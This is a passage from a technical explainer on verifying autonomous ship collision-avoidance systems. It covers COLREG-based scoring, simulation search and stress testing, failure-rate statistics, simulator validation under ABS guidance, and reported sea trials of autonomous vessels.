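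COLREG gives no such figures. Rule 8 calls for a change "large enough to be readily apparent" to the other vessel, and Rule 16 for "early and substantial action". Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to follow rules 14 to 16, which cover head-on and crossing encounters. They left out rules 6 and 8, on safe speed and action to avoid collision, because these are particularly hard to quantify.

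Larsen and colleagues penalised the program according to a risk index rather than scoring it against the wording of each rule. The index is based on the closest approach, the other ship's distance and bearing, and how directly it was approaching. It is higher for ships on the starboard side, which encourages the program to turn to starboard in head-on encounters so that the other ship passes to port. Larsen and colleagues started with weights from earlier publications and adjusted them until the program behaved as they wanted. The index is useful for training, but because they tuned it this way, a low value is not independent proof that the program follows COLREG.

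Good seamanship is even harder to express as a set of thresholds. Half a mile may be uncomfortably close in open water but impossible to keep in a narrow channel. An experienced officer may also know that a ferry is about to slow down for its berth, which a calculation based on constant speed would miss.

Under Rule 17, the duties of the ship with the right of way change during an encounter. It must first keep its course and speed. It may act when the other ship is clearly not giving way, and must act when the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. The tester has to decide when each stage begins, which is difficult because it depends on how well both ships can turn. Rule 2 also allows a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, so a scoring program could mark a sensible manoeuvre as a violation.

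Testers can check their thresholds by asking experienced mariners to judge a sample of simulated tracks without seeing the scores. If the mariners object to tracks that the program passed, the thresholds are too lenient. The sample should include some tracks that the program failed, because overly strict thresholds would make developers look for faults that don't exist. Developers should avoid using exactly the same thresholds for training and testing. Otherwise, a system could learn to turn 30.1 degrees whenever the minimum is 30, even where a mariner would make a much clearer turn.

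### Scoring how close a ship came to breaking a rule

A pass or fail result gives a search program little information about where to look next. Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, write requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing how values may change over time. A program can then calculate a robustness score, which measures how far the ship is from the boundary between meeting the requirement (a positive score) and failing it (a negative score).

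For the requirement "always stay farther than d from the other ship", the score is

ρ = minimum over time of (distance − d)

If the required distance is 0.5 nautical miles and the closest approach is 0.42, the score is −0.08, which is a violation. A closest approach of 0.51 nautical miles gives a score of 0.01. That run passes, but a slightly faster or later ship might not, so similar encounters are worth testing.

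"Eventually" requirements use the largest value instead of the smallest. Suppose the ship has to change course by at least 30 degrees within two minutes, and the largest change in that time is 22 degrees, so the score is −8. When both requirements apply, the combined score is the lower of the two, so −8 would hide the −0.08 for distance because degrees and miles have different scales. Dividing each score by its limit gives −0.27 for the turn and −0.16 for the distance. The turn is still the worse violation, but the tester should decide whether that ranking reflects the actual danger, because the lower score guides the search.

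The distance score depends only on the moment when the ships are closest. Two ships that are 0.42 miles apart for one second get the same score as two that stay that close for ten minutes. The simulator can miss the closest moment if it records positions too rarely. Ships approaching each other at a combined speed of 24 knots cover about 120 metres in ten seconds, so if the simulator records positions every ten seconds, a direct hit could appear as a miss by 60 metres.

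### One hundred successes out of one hundred

Larsen and colleagues tested their trained program in head-on encounters and in crossings from each side, and it behaved correctly in all 100 runs of each kind. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate for each kind could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which would mean about four failures a week on a ship with 20 such encounters a day.

Even this limit applies only to encounters like those in the test. The other ship's starting angle and course varied by no more than five degrees from their default values. The sea was calm, and the simulated vessel was a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship. Larsen and colleagues say the same behaviour is not guaranteed in more complex encounters. They also tested the program on recorded traffic in the Trondheim Fjord area, including a narrow entrance with two-way traffic and a group of several hundred small islands.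 They show tracks from these tests but don't report success rates.

Later researchers have tested more complicated encounters. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) simulated a 320-metre tanker in the Imazu problems, a 1987 set that includes 18 encounters with several ships, and in a new set of encounters with one other ship. Their program avoided collisions in all of them, though again in a calm sea. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* also used Imazu encounters, to test a planner that uses mathematical optimisation instead of learning. The planner stops the ship if it can't find a permitted velocity, so a full test would have to include traffic in which stopping is dangerous.

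A standard set such as the Imazu problems makes it easier to compare systems but doesn't provide a failure rate. The 18 encounters were chosen for their difficulty, so they are not a random sample of what a ship meets. Developers also know them in advance and can adjust their programs until they handle all 18.

### Choosing encounters from millions

The simplest way to go beyond a fixed list is to vary each parameter in equal steps. DNV's Ship Traffic Generator, which Sitorus and colleagues use, creates encounters from settings such as the other ship's relative bearing and speed and the time until the ships meet. A full grid of six parameters with ten values each has a million encounters. If the grid tests bearings of 40 and 50 degrees, it can still miss a failure that occurs only between 41 and 49. Sampling methods such as Sobol sequences spread a chosen number of encounters more evenly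 across the ranges and test many more values of each parameter, without requiring every combination.

Recorded AIS traffic has more realistic speeds, routes and frequencies, but it contains few near-collisions and leaves out boats without AIS. The recorded ships also can't respond to the ship under test. If the ship under test slows down to let a ferry pass, the ferry continues as it did in the recording, even if a real captain would have changed course. This can produce collisions that wouldn't happen at sea or hide ones that would.

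Testers can use clustering to reduce the number of encounters they simulate. They generate many encounters, keep those that could be dangerous, group similar ones and simulate one example from each group. They can also group accident reports, for instance by visibility, traffic and type of encounter, and build simulations around the most common combinations. Clustering removes near-duplicates, but the chosen example may be easier than the rest of its group. A cluster of night crossings might contain both fast and slow ships, and an example with a slow ship would miss a failure that occurs only with fast ones. Accident reports also can't cover mistakes that only a new kind of software would make.

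Torben and colleagues use the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an untested encounter's robustness score from the scores of similar encounters. The model also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which is larger where the tester has run few simulations. The search favours encounters with low estimated scores or high uncertainty.

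Suppose the model estimates a margin of 0.20 miles for one encounter, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.30 miles for another, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The lower limits, two standard deviations below the estimates, are 0.10 and −0.10 miles. A search that picks the lowest limit would test the second encounter next, although its estimated margin is larger. The method updates the model after each simulation and continues until it finds a violation or has covered the whole range of encounters with the required confidence.

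Torben and colleagues applied the method to collision avoidance on a small high-speed vessel, which was required to keep a safe distance, complete its mission and follow COLREG. They report that the method finished in a feasible time and found failures that would be hard to find manually or by brute force.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that similar encounters have similar scores. Avoidance software may treat a ship at a bearing of 4 degrees as head-on and one at 6 degrees as crossing, and choose a different manoeuvre for each. The score can then change abruptly between those bearings, and the model's uncertainty estimates may be too low near the boundary. A tester who knows where the software switches rules should add encounters on both sides of each switch.

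In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that runs similar searches for systems with learned parts. The tester describes the permitted scenes in a language called Scenic and writes the requirements in temporal logic. VerifAI chooses a scene, runs it in a connected simulator and can use the score to choose the next one. It collects the failures in a table, which helps developers find shared causes or select new training examples. Its developers have used it on self-driving cars and on a camera system that steers taxiing aircraft. To use it for ships, a developer would have to connect a maritime simulator and supply the COLREG requirements.

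### Training other ships to cause a collision

The methods above usually choose the conditions of an encounter before it starts. In adaptive stress testing, a search program also changes the conditions during the encounter, in response to what the system under test does. Engineers first used it to find failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In its original form, the method looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. For example, three independent disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.001. If this sequence led to a failure, the search would choose it over one with a combined probability of 0.0001.

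Earlier maritime versions controlled the other ship's acceleration continuously, which could make it chase the ship under test unrealistically. Sitorus and colleagues let the search program change only the route. The program controls two ships, which both start on a straight course. After 250 seconds, it can add up to five waypoints per ship, turning the ship by up to 30 degrees at each one. A ship has to come within 300 metres of one waypoint before the program chooses the next, and each new waypoint has to bring the ship closer to its destination.

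The search program is trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a penalty if an encounter ends without a collision, and the penalty increases with the final distance between the ships. During the encounter, it receives a reward for steering towards a point where it could intercept the ship under test and a penalty for abrupt changes of direction. It doesn't have access to the full internal state of the simulation, so one version has a memory of earlier observations.

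The avoidance system under test was deliberately simple. When it predicted a close approach within a set time, it reduced the throttle to half and turned to starboard by a fixed angle. If both other ships were a threat, it responded only to the one with the higher risk score until the next decision. This was a known weakness. An earlier version of the search, with only one other ship, found near-collisions but no collisions.

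Sitorus and colleagues used DNV's generator to create 100 traffic cases, which they used for both training and scoring. They trained each of three reinforcement-learning methods five times, with a budget of ten million decisions per run. An encounter contains at most ten decisions, so each run simulated at least a million encounters. Most runs took over five days on 64 processor cores.

| Search method | Mean collisions in 100 cases | Lowest and highest | Mean training time |
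|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation with memory | 66.8 | 64 and 69 | 5.4 days |
| The same without memory | 65.2 | 58 and 71 | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8 | 43 and 57 | 7.1 days |

In the run that Sitorus and colleagues examine most closely, the version with memory caused collisions in 68 of the 100 cases. They conclude that memory helps, but its average advantage is only 1.6 collisions, and with five runs of each version, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The results with memory did vary less between runs. Soft actor-critic found fewer collisions overall, but in one case it turned sharply into the path of a much faster ship and caused a collision that the other two methods missed. A tester with enough computing time should therefore use more than one search method.

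The study doesn't compare these methods with random waypoints or straight courses, so it isn't clear how many of the collisions needed a trained search to find. It also doesn't test the search on traffic cases that were left out of training. Some cases without a collision are poor evidence that the avoidance system worked. In one, one other ship started too far away to reach the ship under test, and another was too slow.

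The researchers then changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard. The search program, still trained against the starboard version, caused only 19 collisions in 100 cases. After another ten million decisions of training with both versions, it caused 55 in 100 with either version. Most of the apparent improvement in safety had come from using a search trained against a different system. Developers who update their software therefore need to retrain the search as well as repeat the old tests.

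### Failures found and failure rates

Because the other ships were steered to cause collisions, the 68 collisions don't imply that the avoidance system would fail in 68 per cent of encounters at sea. Sitorus and colleagues distinguish between searching for any failure (falsification), searching for the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only falsification doesn't require realistic frequencies of encounters. A developer who discovers that the software ignores a second ship can fix the fault without knowing how often two ships approach at once.

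The developer needs to check whether each collision was avoidable. If another ship turns towards the container ship when they are only 200 metres apart, perhaps no manoeuvre could prevent the collision. The developer can replay the encounter with other manoeuvres or a different avoidance system. If any of these avoids the collision, the software is at least partly to blame. If none does, the encounter is poor evidence against the software, although it may show that the ship should have slowed down earlier.

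The search for the most likely failure also depends on where its probabilities come from. Sitorus and colleagues penalise abrupt turns using a probability curve they chose rather than measured from real traffic. This makes the ships move more smoothly, but it doesn't make two crews likely to steer repeatedly towards a collision.

To estimate a failure rate, the tester can draw encounters at random with the frequencies expected in service. If failures are rare, this takes a very large number of simulations. Importance sampling reduces the work by simulating dangerous encounters more often and giving each one less weight in the result:

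p = (1/n) · Σ wᵢFᵢ

Fᵢ is 1 if encounter i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the encounter's probability at sea divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose two ships approach at once in one of every 1,000 encounters at sea. A tester simulates 10,000 encounters and makes half of them two-ship encounters. The avoidance system fails in 250 of these 5,000 and in none of the 5,000 ordinary ones, an unweighted failure rate of 2.5 per cent. Each two-ship encounter is weighted by its frequency at sea divided by its frequency in the simulations, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate at sea is therefore 250 × 0.002/10,000, or one failure in 20,000 encounters.

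This estimate assumes that ordinary encounters never cause a failure. With no failures in 5,000 of them, the 95 per cent upper bound on their failure rate is about six in 10,000, which is 12 times the estimated contribution from two-ship encounters. To claim a low overall rate, the tester must test many more ordinary encounters, even though they are unlikely to reveal new faults. The claim also depends on the traffic data. If two-ship encounters are ten times as common as assumed, they cause ten times as many failures as estimated.

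### Coverage and when to stop

The scenario generator in *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* is meant to search for poor performance and eventually cover enough of the possible encounters. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes SEAOPS, a Norwegian project in which DNV also set out to develop an automatic tool for large-scale testing. Neither aim defines how much coverage or testing is enough.

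One way to measure coverage is to divide the possible encounters into cells and count how many cells the tests have reached. For example, four types of encounter, three ranges of visibility, three sea states and three traffic levels make 108 cells. Running one simulation in each gives 100 per cent coverage but little information about how often the system fails in any of them. The tester needs about 300 random encounters from a cell, with no failures, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate there is below 1 per cent. Doing this for all 108 cells takes about 32,400 simulations.

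The result also depends on how the tester defines the cells. If a single cell covers all visibility below two miles, every test in it could take place at 1.9 miles and miss failures in thick fog. Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests execute, but this is less useful for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code with the same parameters.

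Another measure is how often the tests still reveal new kinds of failure. Suppose 10,000 random encounters reveal 12 kinds of failure, four of which occurred only once. A standard estimate (Good–Turing) puts the chance that the next encounter reveals a new kind at 4 in 10,000. The estimate doesn't apply to a guided search, which may find the same weakness hundreds of times and miss others.

Torben and colleagues' method stops once the estimated scores are above zero with the required confidence across the whole range. This rule is reasonable if the statistical model is accurate and the range includes the conditions that matter. Stress testing has no equivalent rule, and Sitorus and colleagues stopped when they reached their budget. In their summary of safety validation, a system can count as safe if a finite search finds no failures or if its estimated failure probability is low enough. Finding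 no failures is much weaker evidence, because a poor search could also miss them.

A tester can check the search by adding faults to a copy of the avoidance software, such as ignoring every ship that overtakes from port or reacting 30 seconds late. If the search misses these faults, the tester shouldn't trust it when it finds nothing wrong with the original. The faults should vary in how hard they are to find, since almost any search will detect a fault that stops the ship from ever turning.

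The verification and validation plan should state the minimum coverage, the computing budget and the planted faults that the search must find before the tester can stop. After the developer corrects a real failure found by the search, the tester should repeat that encounter and earlier ones that the system passed, then run a new search, because the correction can cause failures in other encounters. For example, a change that makes the ship turn earlier for a ferry on one side could take it into the path of a tanker on the other.

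## How well do simulator results carry over to the sea?

Correcting a fault found in a simulator makes a ship safer only if the fault also exists at sea. If the simulated ship turns more slowly than the real one, tests will find collisions that the real ship would avoid, and the developer may spend weeks on a problem that doesn't exist. If it turns too quickly, dangerous encounters will look safe, which is worse. Engineers call such differences the sim-to-real gap, and for ships they come mainly from how the simulator models the hull and engine, the weather, the camera images, the radar and the people steering other ships.

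### Where simulators differ from the sea

A hull model calculates how a ship responds to its rudder and propeller. Engineers estimate the model's coefficients from tank tests, calculations or sea trials, but the right values change with the ship's load and the depth of the water. In the crossing encounter in the previous section, the container ship lost about a tenth of a mile of passing distance for each minute it delayed its turn. If the real ship responds as though it had turned a minute later than the simulated one, a passing distance of 0.55 miles in the simulator becomes about 0.45 miles at sea, which breaks a half-mile limit that the software met in the simulator.

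Many ship models calculate only forward, sideways and turning motion. This is often enough for testing how a system chooses its course, but it leaves out rolling, pitching and heaving, which move the camera. If a camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, two degrees of pitch shift the horizon by about 43 pixels, which is more than the height of many distant boats in the image.

A uniform current matters less for collisions than for groundings, because it carries both ships along equally. If a simulator leaves out a half-knot cross-current, its estimate of the ship's position relative to a shoal is wrong by about 300 metres after 20 minutes. Wind affects ships unequally, since a container ship with a tall stack catches more of it than a low, loaded tanker.

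Waves reflect radar pulses, and their echoes, called sea clutter, can hide a small boat or look like one. A simple simulator adds false echoes at random, but tracking software can easily reject these by waiting for several echoes in nearly the same place. If a random false echo appears at a given spot on 1 per cent of the antenna's sweeps, the chance of one appearing there on three sweeps in a row is one in a million. But a real wave crest can return echoes on several successive sweeps, so the simulator has to reproduce how long false echoes last as well as how many there are.

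The people steering other ships are probably the hardest to model. They may give way late, agree on a manoeuvre by radio or misunderstand what the autonomous ship is doing. If every simulated ship obeys COLREG promptly, a program trained among them can learn to rely on prompt compliance. If the simulated ships never react, the program may learn to make needlessly large detours, which could confuse real crews. A developer can compare simulated traffic with AIS records, for example by measuring how far apart two ships are when the one that must give way starts to turn. The averages could match even if the simulator has none of the very late turns that cause most of the danger.

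The gaps have different effects on a perception model, such as a camera detector, and on a navigation policy, the learned function that chooses the ship's heading or speed.

| Gap | Perception model | Navigation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hull and propulsion | Little effect | Wrong turning and stopping distances |
| Wind and waves | Camera motion, spray and boats hidden behind waves | Wrong drift and poor course-keeping |
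| Rendered images | Extra or missing detection errors | No direct effect if the policy receives only positions |
| Radar clutter | False targets and hidden boats | Sudden or missing contacts |
| Human-steered ships | Little effect | Wrong expectations about who will give way |

A developer can therefore test a policy without realistic pictures, and test a detector on recordings without a hull model. A test of the whole system needs all five models, because an undetected boat and a slow turn may be harmless alone but cause a collision together.

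### Rendered images and photographs

Rendered images may be out of distribution for a detector trained on photographs. The water may be too regular, the edges too sharp and the camera noise missing. As with boats pasted into photographs, these differences can cause both misses and detections that wouldn't occur at sea.

If the run-time monitor flags most rendered frames as unfamiliar, the simulated ship may spend the whole test in a degraded state. Training the detector and monitor on rendered images can reduce these errors, but it also changes their parameters, so the developer would be testing a different system unless the retrained version is the one that goes to sea.

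A tester can measure how well simulator results carry over by rendering copies of real photographs, with the same boats, camera position and light, and running the detector on both. The tester also needs to compare which boats the detector misses, because the overall scores can match even when the misses differ. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 boats in both sets. If it misses the same ten boats in each, the simulator reproduces its weaknesses well. If it misses ten different boats, a failure in the simulator is a poor guide to failures at sea.

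The best-known comparison of simulated and real results concerns cars. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) made virtual copies of real road videos and used them to test programs that follow vehicles from frame to frame. Programs trained on real data behaved similarly in the real and virtual scenes. The researchers also found that changing only the weather in the virtual scenes could drastically reduce the performance of otherwise good trackers.

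Engineers use road scenes to study the gap between simulated and real images. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses 1,064 matched pairs of real and simulated road images, along with images from a one-sixteenth-scale model car and its simulated twin. Object detectors can get similar scores on real and simulated driving images, but it is still hard to show that a simulation is accurate without real images for comparison.

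These results are only indirect evidence for ships. To copy a road scene in a simulator, researchers need the positions of the camera, the cars and the road. To copy a sea scene, they would also need the shapes of individual waves, such as one that hides half of a kayak, and nobody records those. Maritime testers can instead match the boat, the sun and the average wave height, then compare miss rates over many frames without expecting each simulated frame to match its real counterpart.

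### How to validate a simulator

ABS's *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024) sets out a general procedure that begins with a written statement of the simulator's intended use. For the container ship, this statement might be "to test whether the avoidance software keeps half a mile from other ships in open water, in waves of up to two metres". A simulator accurate enough for this might be useless for testing a berthing system, where an error of a few metres matters.

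The next step is to decide how much depends on the simulator. In ABS's sample method, its influence on a decision has the score

2R + 2 − S

R is 0 if the results only provide information, 1 if they lead to a recommendation that a person considers, and 2 if a decision follows from them automatically. S ranges from 0, if there are no other credible data or models, to 2, if there are plenty of data from a real or similar system and results from another credible model. For example, if a flag state uses simulation results as a recommendation, R is 1. The score is then 4 (high influence) without other evidence and 2 (moderate influence) with plenty of it.

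ABS combines this score with the consequences of a wrong decision. A faulty avoidance system could put people in immediate danger, so the simulator's overall criticality is high in both cases. The developer therefore has to check the simulator thoroughly even when other evidence is available.

ABS divides the checks into three stages. In the first, reviewers check whether the model's assumptions are reasonable for the intended use, for instance whether it can ignore rolling. In the second, called verification, programmers look for errors in the code and the calculations. They might halve the simulator's time step and repeat an encounter. The original step was probably short enough if the closest distance between the ships changes by two metres, but not if it changes by 100. The third stage, results validation, compares the output with the real world.

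Teams usually check a hull model against recorded manoeuvres of the real ship. They give the simulated ship the same starting speed and rudder commands, then compare the tracks. If the real ship needs a width of 420 metres to turn around at full rudder and the simulated ship needs 440 metres, the error is about 5 per cent, which the team compares with a limit set beforehand. A zigzag test, in which the helm goes repeatedly from one side to the other, also shows how quickly the ship starts and stops turning.

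If engineers adjust the coefficients until the simulated turning circle matches the real one, the match is not independent evidence. ABS lists setting aside some of the data for validation as a solution, as in machine learning. It also recommends checking the models both separately and combined. This matters because errors can cancel out. A simulated rudder that moves too slowly, on a hull that responds too strongly, might produce the right turning circle but get a short emergency manoeuvre wrong.

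A team can check the simulator as a whole by replaying encounters the ship has already had. The simulator starts from the recorded positions, speeds and weather, the other ships follow their recorded tracks, and the software under test chooses the manoeuvre again. The simulated and real tracks will never match exactly. A heading error of two degrees puts a ship travelling at 12 knots about 130 metres off its real track after ten minutes. The team can instead compare events, such as when the ship turned, which side it passed on and how close it came. ABS calls this kind of comparison "event validity".

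Replays with recorded traffic can't show whether simulated crews react realistically, because the recorded ships don't react at all. The Turing test, one of the subjective methods in the ABS notes, could help. Experts try to tell real output from simulated output without knowing which is which. Experienced officers could do this with tracks of ships giving way, or with radar pictures in rough seas. Their reasons for picking out the simulated ones may show what to correct. Even if they can't tell the difference, the simulator may still be wrong in ways that a neural network would detect but a person wouldn't.

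The team can then use the measured errors to set a margin for the software's own tests. Suppose replays show that the simulator's passing distances are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05 miles. A simulated pass at 0.56 miles meets the half-mile minimum, but the lower 95 per cent limit for the real distance is 0.56 − 1.645 × 0.05, or 0.48 miles. The software would have to pass at about 0.58 miles in this simulator to give 95 per cent confidence that the real ship would stay at least half a mile away. The recorded positions also contain errors, so the team shouldn't attribute the whole difference to the simulator.

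ABS rates a simulator's validation from 0 to 2. A score of 2 requires the key outputs to agree with data from the real system in a representative environment. Comparison with data from a sufficiently similar system earns a 1, and little or no comparison earns a 0. A newly designed ship that needs simulation results for its provisional certificate will usually have few recordings of its own, so its simulator may have to be validated against data from a sister ship. Validation is one of nine credibility factors in the ABS notes. Others include the quality of the input data, the treatment of uncertainty and how closely the proposed use resembles earlier ones.

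A validation can also become outdated. Digital twins update their parameters with data from the ship, for instance as weed grows on the hull, and may move into conditions for which nobody has validated them. ABS therefore recommends reviewing the acceptance decision regularly. It also warns that simulation results are "not a substitute for testing".

### From simulation to a 17-ton vessel

*Sim2Sea* describes a navigation policy that researchers trained entirely in simulation and then ran, without further training, on a 17-ton vessel designed to run without a crew. They believe this was the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of this size. The policy receives positions from satellite navigation, AIS, radar and charts, and chooses one of 18 headings. It has to reach a destination without hitting the shore, fixed obstacles or moving vessels.

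The researchers took several measures against the gap. Their ship model calculates separate forces from the hull, propeller and rudder. They added small random errors to the policy's inputs and commands, and gave each training run a different current, using the formula

v = A · f(t) · d + ε · r(t)

A is the current's peak strength and d is its main direction, both chosen at random for each run. The factor f(t) varies between 0.8 and 1, and the last term adds a small random disturbance. Varying the simulation like this, called domain randomisation, keeps a policy from relying on one exact version of the simulated world. But the main direction stays fixed during a run, so the training doesn't include a current that runs one way outside a harbour and another way in the entrance.

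The policy also uses a series of recent observations, so it can infer how momentum and current are affecting the vessel. A separate check removes headings that would soon lead to a collision if other vessels kept their present course and speed. The researchers tested the complete system and three alternatives on two simulated maps, each two kilometres square.

| Method | Success on the coastline map | Success on the port map |
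|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| Learning with rewards for following COLREG | 83% | 77% |
| Learning with rewards for collision-free headings | 77% | 47% |
| Collision-free headings without learning | 70% | 67% |

The first row is consistent with 28 and 27 successes in 30 runs. With so few runs, the 95 per cent upper bounds on the failure rates are about 20 and 24 per cent. The scores count arrivals and don't measure whether the policy obeyed COLREG. The moving obstacles followed set routes at constant speed and never reacted, so the simulator did not model how human crews behave.

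At sea, the vessel travelled at a fixed 10 knots, and the policy updated its heading once a second. The coastline and fixed obstacles were simulated, while the system received data on real vessels through AIS. A qualified operator stayed aboard and could take over at any time. The trial therefore tested the hull model and the effects of currents and control delays, but not whether the system could detect a breakwater or a boat without AIS.

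The complete policy reached its destinations smoothly and without collisions. A version trained without domain randomisation kept swinging its heading from side to side. A version without the series of recent observations manoeuvred erratically and had collisions. Earlier simulations had shown that removing the recent observations made the policy worse. They had not included the version without domain randomisation, so its unsteady steering was first seen at sea.

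The paper shows six tracks, one for each version in each scenario, but doesn't state the number of real runs, how many ships the vessel met or whether the operator intervened. If the complete policy made only the two runs shown, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 78 per cent. The trial is good evidence that such a transfer is possible, and the comparison suggests why it worked, but the trial gives almost no information about how often the policy would fail.

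### Sea trials and ships in service

The largest programme of commercial trials is MEGURI2040 in Japan, which the charity The Nippon Foundation launched in 2020. Six ships took part in its first stage, from January to March 2022. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025) reports that the trials included the crowded waters of Tokyo Bay and a voyage of about 750 kilometres from Tomakomai to Oarai, which took more than 18 hours. Even if nobody had to intervene on that voyage, 18 hours without a failure can only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures occur on average less than about once every six hours.

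Four ships are now in commercial service with autonomous functions. The 500-passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto received its certificate in December 2025 after two inspections. The first, at the design stage, allowed it to sail as an "initial" autonomous ship, with people still involved in every task of the navigation system, and the second allowed it to operate autonomously. The container ship Genbu, the cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 and the smaller container ship Mikage followed between January and March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

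All four ships can operate without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions, which the foundation compares to Level 4 for cars. The Nippon Foundation (2026) reported these achievements to IMO's Maritime Safety Committee in May. Its announcements give the routes and the dates of certification, but not the number of encounters, the distance each ship has sailed autonomously or how often people took over. Those figures would be particularly useful for Hokuren Maru No. 2, because its 1,600-kilometre round trip passes through thick fog and many fishing boats. Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse data from all four ships as it prepares for wider commercial use around 2030.

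Two Norwegian vessels show how long it can take to get from a working ship to an uncrewed one. Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship, carries fertiliser along a seven-mile route between Herøya and Brevik. In 2021 the plan was to start operating it remotely late that year, but it entered commercial service with a crew, and regulations required two years of crewed operation before the authorities would consider remote control. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes the electric vessel Marit, which was designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew but still had two people aboard while awaiting final approval. Thousands of crossings of the same short route would be strong evidence that a system works there, but weak evidence for a route with different traffic.

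Avikus has sold its system more widely than any of these projects, though the system still requires an officer on the bridge. In 2022, its parent company HD Hyundai said that an earlier version had steered the gas carrier Prism Courage for about half of a 20,000-kilometre voyage from the United States to South Korea and had avoided other ships about 100 times. Even if all 100 encounters went well, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per cent, the same as for Larsen and colleagues' simulated encounters.

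Avikus and its partners are studying whether a very large ore carrier could leave its bridge unattended in the open ocean under defined low-risk conditions. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that they will use operational data, including the crew's response times, to decide where automation should hand over to people. ABS will review the concept independently. This is a concept study, so it provides no evidence yet about how the system performs.

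Inland vessels face denser traffic. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* reports that the 135-metre container vessel Letitia left its berth, sailed through the port of Rotterdam among ordinary traffic and docked at another terminal by itself. The skipper could intervene at any moment. The demonstration shows that the system can complete such a trip, but companies have little reason to publicise trips that go badly, so the success rate among reported trips is probably higher than the true rate.

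### Takeovers and breakdowns

The best-documented failures of an uncrewed vessel's voyages had little to do with navigation. The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a 15-metre research vessel, set out across the Atlantic in June 2021, but mechanical problems forced it back after three days. It tried again in April 2022. After about a month, the circuit that charged the generator's starter batteries developed a fault, and the vessel diverted to Halifax, Canada, and was towed the last 186 nautical miles. It reached Plymouth, Massachusetts, on 30 June.

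A simulator that searches only for dangerous encounters would not reveal a fault in a charging circuit. On a crewed ship, an engineer might repair such a fault within hours. A simulation for an uncrewed ship therefore needs to include breakdowns of the generator, steering gear and communications, and should continue until the ship reaches a fallback state or help arrives. IMO's list for the test plan includes reactions to faults and failures, but the developer has to identify which faults to test.

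When people are aboard, a takeover is the closest equivalent to a failed voyage. But the number of takeovers is hard to interpret, because a cautious officer may take control in encounters the software would have handled, and an inattentive one may leave the software in control when it's making a mistake. A team can investigate each takeover by reconstructing the encounter in a simulator and letting the software continue from the moment the officer took control. If the simulator also reproduces the ship's recorded track in the minutes before the takeover, the team has some reason to trust what it predicts next.

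Useful service statistics would include the distance sailed under autonomous control, the number and type of encounters, the visibility and sea state, and the reason for each takeover. They would also include what the simulator predicts would have happened without the takeover. Regulators could then check whether earlier simulations had included the kind of problem that led to it. If the software passed simulations that included the problem, the simulator or the pass mark is probably wrong. If no simulation included it, the scenarios need extending.

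### Rare events

Supporters of simulation argue that it is the only practical way to test rare events. Michael Kei, ABS's vice president for technology, told Riviera, a maritime news service, that virtual tests let developers explore rare events and extreme conditions that would be difficult or unsafe to reproduce at sea. He recommends combining them with real-world tests. The argument is persuasive for near-collisions, since no flag state would let a developer put two loaded tankers on a collision course as a test.

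However, engineers validate simulators with recordings, and there are few recordings of rare events. ABS recommends that validation conditions match the conditions of use where possible, because extrapolation adds uncertainty. Suppose the container ship's team has compared its hull model with the real ship in waves of up to two metres. A simulated manoeuvre to avoid a collision in four-metre waves then depends on extrapolation. ABS also lists tests under extreme conditions, but these only check whether the results are plausible, and a plausible result can still be wrong.

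The objection is strongest when the physical conditions are rare. In a storm, the models of the waves, the hull and the radar clutter could all be wrong at the same time. Three ships meeting on a calm, clear day may be an unusual encounter, but the team can validate its models of the hull, radar and camera in those ordinary conditions. Simulation is then good evidence for how the ship would move. It is weaker evidence for what the other crews would do, because people under pressure may behave very differently from the average officer in the AIS records.

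Some tests fall between pure simulation and a dangerous trial. Engineers can test a scale model in steep waves in a tank, and a crewed ship can record radar and camera data in a storm while an officer steers. Sim2Sea's arrangement could also help. If a real ship in open water receives data about a virtual ship on a collision course, its software has to turn the ship in real wind and waves, but nobody gets hurt if it turns too late. This doesn't test whether the software can detect the other ship, but the team can test that separately on the storm recordings.

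For conditions that the data do not cover, developers can vary the uncertain parts of the simulator. If the avoidance software keeps a safe distance whether the ship turns 20 per cent more widely or more tightly than expected, the exact turning radius matters little. If it does so only at the expected radius, the team needs better measurements before it can rely on the result. This method covers uncertainty only in the quantities the team varies, so it cannot account for effects that the simulator leaves out.

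A failure under extreme simulated conditions is still worth investigating, because it may reveal a mistake in the software's logic that also matters in ordinary weather. Repeated successes under those conditions are much weaker evidence, since they may all depend on the same simulator error. If the container ship's team has no recordings from waves above two metres, the flag state could at first limit autonomous operation to waves of up to two metres, then raise the limit as crewed voyages provide data from rougher seas.

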